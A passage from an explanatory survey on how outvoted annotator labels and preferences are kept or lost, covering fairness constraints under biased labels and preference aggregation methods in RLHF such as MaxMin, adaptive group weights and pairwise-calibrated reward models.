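They applied this to a collection of 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity. On comments that about 60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.18. A 6–4 vote becomes roughly 65/35. (The paper's own example gives 54% and 28%, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

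Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary model that always gives the majority label. Its majority-aligned accuracy is 100% by definition. It matched 99.7% of primary labels for choosing a word's meaning, 91.1% for recognising objects in images, 79.5% for rating adult content and 62.6% for judging whether news articles were credible. The ROC AUC of a real toxicity model also fell, from 0.97 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, and guessing gives 0.5.

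These figures show how many people would disagree with a "perfect" model, but a model that departed from majority labels would not score higher. The majority label on any single item is the answer that most annotators agree with, so the "perfect" model already has the highest possible accuracy. Every annotator counts equally in the adjusted score, so a small group that shares a view is still outvoted. The jury system that Gordon and colleagues built a year later lets a developer change that weighting.

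The adjustment for slips is also incomplete. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, which gave a good estimate of that person's primary label. The adjustment closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy on the ordinary labels and accuracy on these estimated primary labels.

### How a fairness rule can raise accuracy

If the labels are biased against a group, a model can score worse on them because it is closer to the truth. Wick, Panda and Tristan demonstrated this in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using simulated bias because real datasets rarely include unbiased labels to compare against. In one experiment, they took records of whether defendants in a Florida county had reoffended and treated them as the true labels. They then changed some of the labels in a way that depended on the defendants' group, and trained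 classifiers on the altered labels.

A fairness rule pushed some of the classifiers to give both groups the positive label equally often. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower against the altered labels, but they scored higher against the original labels than a classifier without a fairness rule.

This result depends on the assumption that the true labels are unrelated to group membership, which Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal". They sampled the test data to make this assumption true. When they tested on data in which the groups did differ, the fairness rule reduced accuracy when the bias in the labels was small and improved it only when the bias was large.

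*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a related result for a different rule, equal opportunity, which requires the model to have the same recall for both groups. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 job applicants, 800 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one. Half of the applicants in each group have applications that look strong, and 90% of that half are qualified, compared with 10% of the other half. The person labelling the training data marks 60% of the qualified applicants in the smaller group as unqualified.

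The smaller group has 100 strong applications, 90 of them from qualified people. After the mislabelling, only 36 of the 100 carry the label "qualified". An ordinary model learns to reject them all, and its accuracy for the smaller group looks good:

| Rule for the smaller group | Accuracy on the biased labels | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 80% | 50% |
| Accept strong applications | 66% | 90% |

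Equal opportunity rules out the first option. Rejecting everyone in the smaller group gives that group a recall of zero, so the model would have to reject everyone in the larger group too. That would avoid 28 apparent errors in the smaller group but add 320 in the larger one. Accepting strong applications from both groups satisfies the rule with the fewest apparent errors, and it is also the most accurate policy on the true labels.

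Blum and Stangl's proof requires several assumptions:

- The best possible model gives the positive label to the same share of each group and makes errors equally often in both.
- Its errors, and the mislabelling, are unrelated to anything else about the person.
- The mislabelling affects only one group and goes in only one direction.
- The other group is large enough, and the labels aren't too noisy.
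- The model has unlimited training data.

The choice of fairness rule also matters, because requiring equal false-alarm rates as well as equal recall fails under this kind of mislabelling. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data, provided the most accurate model is itself fair and meets a robustness requirement.

Reweighting can also work when mislabelling is the only problem. In the example, counting every "qualified" label in the smaller group four times gives strong applications 144 votes for "qualified" against 64 for "unqualified", so the model accepts them. Unlike a higher label temperature, this boosts only one label for one group.

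The assumption that mislabelling is unrelated to content is hard to accept for offensive posts. If most annotators recognise every blunt insult against a group but miss every coded one, the majority labels will mark only the blunt insults as offensive. A model that catches only those has perfect recall on the majority labels, so a fairness rule that relies on those labels has nothing to correct. An outvoted label from someone who knows the code would identify an insult that the majority missed.

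The theory therefore shows that an accuracy loss can be harmless or even welcome, but it doesn't show that the losses from outvoted labels are. Soft labels impose no fairness rule and use no information about groups. A developer can only tell whether a particular loss is real by using test labels that don't share the majority's bias.

### How a fairness ratio can rise while nobody gains

The fairness gain needs the same scrutiny, because a ratio can improve when a model gets worse for the group that was ahead. Philosophers call this levelling down. In this invented example, a model for legal problems starts with a score of 0.60 for seniors and 0.75 for everyone else:

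| Change | Seniors | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Better for seniors | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Worse for everyone else | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Worse for both | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Better for both | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Ranking the models by this ratio puts the one that is worst for both groups first and the only one that improves for everybody last. *How to Be Fair?*, which analyses Wick and colleagues' results mathematically, also finds that minimising a measure of unfairness doesn't always produce the fairest outcome.

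Levelling down probably doesn't explain the main gain on the legal problems, because overall performance also rose, by as much as seven points. It could explain part of what happened above T = 1, where performance fell and fairness held steady. The fairness score averages over all 33 areas of law with the charity's own weights, but the overall score gives little weight to rare areas, so a model could get worse in one of them without much effect on overall performance.

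Kurniawan and colleagues also set the ratio to 1 when both scores are zero, so a model that scored zero on elder law for both seniors and everyone else would count as perfectly fair in that area. If no lawyer marked an area of law on any request from one side of a comparison, that side scores zero whatever the model predicts. The ratio is then zero too, unless the other side also scores zero. This probably happens for many of the 33 areas in one comparison, which has only eight requests on one side. These fixed ratios don't favour any training method, but they don't measure fairness.

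### Equal for whom?

Researchers test for at least three kinds of equality, and a model can pass one test while failing another. The study of legal problems tests whether a model works equally well for the people it serves. Gupta and colleagues compare recall across the groups that toxic posts target. The irony experiment in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* measures whether a model fits men's and women's labels equally well.

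Suppose a filter checks 100 posts on a forum for seniors and 100 on a forum for students. Toxic posts on each forum attack that forum's members. The seniors' forum has 20 toxic posts, and the filter catches 10 of them, while the students' forum has 50, and the filter catches 40. It also wrongly flags 10 harmless posts on each forum. Its accuracy is 80% on both, but its recall is 50% for posts that attack seniors and 80% for posts that attack students.

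A developer could adjust the filter to catch 16 of the 20 toxic posts on the seniors' forum, but it would then also flag 16 non-toxic posts. Accuracy would still be 80% on both forums, and recall would now be 80% on both.

The filter could still fit one group of annotators better than another. Suppose the test labels follow the judgement of younger annotators, and older annotators would label 40 of the 200 posts differently. If the filter agrees with the younger annotators on 30 of those 40 posts, it could match 80% of the younger annotators' labels but only 70% of the older annotators' labels. Equal recall measured against the younger annotators' labels doesn't measure this difference. It may also be misleading, because older annotators might disagree with younger ones about which posts attack seniors.

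So the narrower recall gap in Gupta and colleagues' tests doesn't confirm the gain on legal problems, and the unchanged gap between men and women on irony doesn't refute it. Wick and colleagues also warn that biased labels may make any fairness measure based on error rates, including equal recall, unreliable.

### What a study should report

A reader can check most of these problems if a study publishes a few more figures from the same trained models:

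- Each group's score before and after the change, with the number of test items behind it. This shows whether a better ratio comes from a gain for one group or a loss for the other.
- Majority-aligned accuracy alongside a score against the vote shares. The two shouldn't be compared in size. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) found that soft F-scores tend to be higher than hard ones, but on the legal problems the majority-trained models scored about 0.65 on soft F1 and 0.75 on hard F1.
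- An average over categories as well as an overall score. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that overall scores can hide poor results on rare categories. On the legal problems, RoBERTa trained on majority labels had a soft F1 of 0.65 overall but only 0.47 when every area of law counted equally.
- Separate results for unanimous and disputed items, since softer predictions can help on disputed items and hurt on unanimous ones.
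- The share of each annotator group that agrees with the model's final answers, if the dataset records the groups.

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft F1 and a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but emphasizing soft F1 when readers need to understand the result. The Jensen–Shannon score can be misleadingly high. For example, if annotators split 50/50 and a model outputs 20/80, the overlap is 0.70 but the Jensen–Shannon score is 0.93. On the legal problems, even the models trained on majority labels had a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.98, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

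These figures don't show whether the model or the majority is right when they disagree. To find out, researchers could take the test items on which the majority-trained model and the model trained on all the labels give different answers, and ask people with relevant knowledge to judge the answers without knowing which model gave which. For the legal problems, elder-law specialists could judge the requests that only one of the models labelled elder law. If they sided with the model trained on all the labels, its lower score against the majority labels would reflect a fault in the test.

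## Whether the same holds when chat models learn from human preferences

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a developer can compare its probabilities with the annotators' votes. A chat model can write too many different answers to list in advance, so developers often show annotators two answers to the same request and ask which is better. An outvoted label is then a vote for the answer that fewer annotators preferred.

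The standard way to use these votes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score (its reward), and then tunes the chat model to write answers that score highly. Outvoted preferences can disappear at either stage.

### A 70/30 split in the reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It turns the rewards of two answers, A and B, into the chance that an annotator prefers A:

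chance of preferring A = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if A's reward is higher by 1.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B. If the developer trains on every vote, the loss is lowest when the formula gives 70%, just as with a soft label. This happens when

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85

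A unanimous vote would make the difference much larger, so its modest size reflects the 30% who disagreed. Keeping only the majority's choice loses that information, as it does with a classifier. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that typical preference datasets keep only that choice even when several people voted on each pair.

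### The same split after tuning

Tuning favours answers with high rewards but penalises the chat model for drifting from its original behaviour. The developer maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the model that does this best, the odds of writing A rather than B are

starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

If both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds become 7/3 raised to the power 1/β.

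| Penalty strength β | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

At a strength of 1, the chat model reproduces the annotators' split. At 0.1, it almost never writes the answer that 30% of them preferred, even though the reward model learned that share correctly. Strengths of 0.1 or lower are common, but their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Training also usually stops before the model reaches this optimum.

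The arithmetic is the same as for label temperature, with β in place of T. Tuning at β = 0.1 changes the model's answers as drastically as a label temperature of 0.1 would change a classifier's training targets.

Losing the less popular answer isn't obviously bad for users as a whole. If users are split like the annotators, a model that always writes A gives 70% of them the answer they prefer. A model that writes A 70% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time gives only 58% of users their preferred answer on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Keeping the split raises the outvoted users' chance of getting their preferred answer from zero to 30%, but lowers everyone else's from 100% to 70%.

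Even when tuning leaves a model with only one answer, outvoted preferences can determine which one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another answer. Suppose six annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, and four rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 12 points, Y gets 14 and Z gets 4. If annotators compare every pair equally often, a reward model trained on all their votes gives Y the highest reward, even though six of the ten prefer X to Y.

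If the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, X beats both rivals by six votes to four and gets the highest reward, even though four people ranked it last. Keeping the outvoted preferences as well gives the highest reward to an answer that nobody ranked last. Freedman warns that the Borda count can also give minority preferences too little weight.

### What a vote for the less popular answer means

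Like a soft label, a 70/30 split between answers A and B doesn't record who voted, so it can't show whether a social group is losing out. It also doesn't show whether the annotators who prefer B object to A. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each answer separately instead of choosing between them. For each of 107 requests, three participants judged three answers. For 79% of the requests, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. For example, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and the larger federation formed in 1963.

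Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner hides valid alternatives. But their participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of requests would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The observed 79% therefore shows mainly that people accept most answers, and is weak evidence about whether they disagree for cultural reasons.

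### Tuning for the worst-served group

An early remedy was to judge a chat model by the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a single reward model must leave some gap between the tuned model and the best one for a given group. The guaranteed gap grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. Their own method has three steps:

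1. Sort annotators into groups by how they vote, and train a reward model for each group.
2. Find the group whose average reward from the current chat model is lowest.
3. Tune the chat model on that group's reward, then return to the second step.

The aim is to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual penalty. Suppose one style of answer gives two groups rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives both 0.5. Averaging across the groups favours the first style, by 0.55 to 0.50, but MaxMin favours the second because its lowest reward is higher.

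Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposing tastes. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the figures were 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing.

They then tuned Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, for three pairs of opposing tastes. GPT-4 compared each tuned model's answers with the original model's on 50 requests. The table shows how often each tuned model won.

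| Tastes | Training | Worst-served group | Average of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | MaxMin | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| | One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| | One reward model, 10:1 groups | 45.1% | 50.1% |
| Second pair | MaxMin | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| | One reward model, equal groups | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| | One reward model, 10:1 groups | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| Third pair | MaxMin | 55.6% | 56.7% |
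| | One reward model, equal groups | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| | One reward model, 10:1 groups | 45.0% | 50.5% |

MaxMin did best for the worst-served group without lowering the average. But its reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups. Compared with that model, MaxMin gained the worst-served group 0.8 to 5.5 points. With 50 requests, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

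*MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin as unstable to train and expensive, since it needs several reward models. Careless annotators may also cause a problem. If they end up in a group of their own, no answer will reliably satisfy them, so MaxMin could keep tuning the model for their mistakes.

### Giving more weight to groups that lag behind

MaxMin gives weight to only one group at each step. A milder rule gives every group some weight, and more to those the model has served badly. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki tested this rule in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and again in *APPA* (2026). "Federated" means that each group keeps its own data and reports only a reward for each of the chat model's answers.

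The system combines these into one reward. Each group's weight is proportional to

e^((1 − h) ÷ 0.1)

where h is a running average of the group's past rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27% and 73%. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the system switches to a plain average.

In these experiments, small chat models were trained to estimate how a typical group would answer opinion survey questions, either by giving each option a share or by ranking the options. They were rewarded for how closely their estimates matched each group's responses, which another model predicted from survey data. Nobody compared two answers. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other.

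The table gives the 2026 results for ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the top places earn the most credit. With four options, a model that puts only a group's favourite in the right place scores 0.4. In each cell, the first number is the average score across groups and the second is the lowest group score.

| Groups and model | Plain average | Worst group only | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
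| Countries, Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma 2 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama 3.2 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

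Across countries, adaptive weights gave all three models their highest average score and their highest score for the worst-served country. The largest gain raised the worst-served country's score by 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461. Gemma's gains were smaller when the models estimated shares instead of ranking options. Its average rose from 0.839 to 0.861, and its score for the worst-served country rose from 0.812 to 0.843.

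The results for US groups are less favourable, and reweighting didn't reliably help the people it was meant to protect. Tuning only for the worst group served that group better with Llama and Qwen. But with Gemma and Qwen, a model trained only on the most common response across all groups did slightly better for the worst-served group (0.318 and 0.239) than any of the three reward methods, although its average was lower.

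In the 2025 study, which used Gemma and treated countries as the groups, adaptive weights with the same kind of ranking reward didn't help the worst-served country either. The average score rose from 0.58 to 0.61, but the worst-served country's score fell from 0.47 to 0.45. (The study's text gives 0.61 as the worst-served group's score, but its results table lists it as the average.) This version switched to a plain average much sooner, which may be why it did less for the worst-served country.

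The plain average in these studies gives each group equal weight regardless of its size, so it isn't a majority vote among people. The experiments compare ways of protecting groups that already have equal weight.

### Several reward models that reproduce the split

A developer can also preserve the split among annotators by training several reward models and giving each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Halpern and colleagues call such a set "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of models that rank A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Training aims to minimise the average squared difference between the two shares.

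For the 70/30 split, a single reward model that counts as a vote for A alone has an error of 0.3² = 0.09. Two reward models that rank the answers in opposite orders have no error if the one that ranks A higher gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. The developer can then tune one chat model on each reward model. Even if each chat model ends up writing the answer its reward model ranks higher almost every time, choosing between them at random by weight produces A about 70% of the time. The system could also show users both answers or let them choose a chat model.

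A small set of reward models can be enough. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number needed for an average error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, however many annotators there are. They also showed that a developer can remove extreme reward models with only a limited loss of fit. Removing them might filter out some mistakes, but it could also filter out rare, well-founded views.

The experiments used four preference datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated preferences. Eight reward models were trained in turn, each to correct the error left by the earlier ones. On every dataset, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error a single model could achieve if it always sided with one answer. Gains tapered off at around six models.

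This benchmark favors the method. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also output 70%, which would give it no error on the example. The advantage of using several models should appear after tuning, but Halpern and colleagues didn't tune any chat models. Instead, they had the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 requests and found that the rankings differed.

The scores also can't show what happens to the worst-served group, because the method uses no information about who voted. It therefore can't distinguish one group being repeatedly outvoted from different annotators being outvoted at different times.

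Freedman's proposal does keep track of individual annotators, by giving each one a personal reward model. A jury of these models votes on the chat model's possible answers, much as in jury learning for toxicity ratings. Freedman has tested the proposal only with simulated annotators.

### How raters and disagreement change a trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of keeping and discarding disagreement in chat models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related requests and scored them on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, on a five-point scale. The 1,761 answers had an average of 3.1 raters each, and raters gave different scores in 85% of cases.

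Some of the disagreement was between demographic and political groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44% higher for Black participants than for white participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. Agreement within each group was also low.

Ali and colleagues then tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a chat model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white participants'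 ratings than on Black participants'.

These differences are small but statistically significant. The scores reflect how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, so they don't show that any group's ratings are better. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini and still suit Black users better.

Another experiment changed how the researchers handled disagreement about toxicity:

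| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than keeping only the majority rating did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, but this can't explain most of the difference. The average rating gives each answer only one score, as the majority rating does, and it achieved about 85% of the extra reduction.

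The majority rating may be a poor summary of the raters' scores here. With about three raters and five possible scores, there will often be no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. If three people give an answer scores of 1, 2 and 5, the "majority" rating is just one of those scores picked at random. This would explain why majority ratings did little better than a single rater's. The result for unanimous ratings was probably weak because only about 260 answers would have had them.

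The experiment shows that keeping disagreement can lower a chat model's measured toxicity. It did not test whether the models served different groups equally, so it does not show whether they became fairer.

### The missing temperature test

Srewa and colleagues reweight known groups. Chakraborty and colleagues reweight groups that they infer from people's votes, which requires knowing which votes came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues come closest to working with outvoted labels themselves, but keep those labels at their natural share, like a soft label at T = 1. Ali and colleagues compare keeping disagreement with removing it, and separately train on one group's ratings at a time. None of these studies gives outvoted preferences extra weight regardless of who expressed them, and none repeats the label temperature test on preference data.

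The result could differ from the one on legal problems, because tuning sharpens the split a second time. If a developer applies a label temperature T to the votes and then tunes with a penalty β, the odds in the 70/30 example become

(7 ÷ 3)^(1 ÷ (T × β))

At β = 0.1, raising T from 1 to 2 reduces the odds of A from about 4,800:1 to 69:1. At T = 10, the chat model writes A 70% of the time again. Upweighting could therefore restore answers that tuning would otherwise eliminate. But it would also restore mistaken preferences, and fewer users would get the answer they prefer.

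Increasing β would also restore the split, but it would weaken tuning on every comparison, including those everybody agreed on, whereas label temperature changes only disputed votes. A useful experiment would vary both and measure how often people in each group get an answer they prefer. Ali and colleagues' public data could support a small version, since it includes several ratings for each answer and the raters' gender, age, ethnicity and politics.
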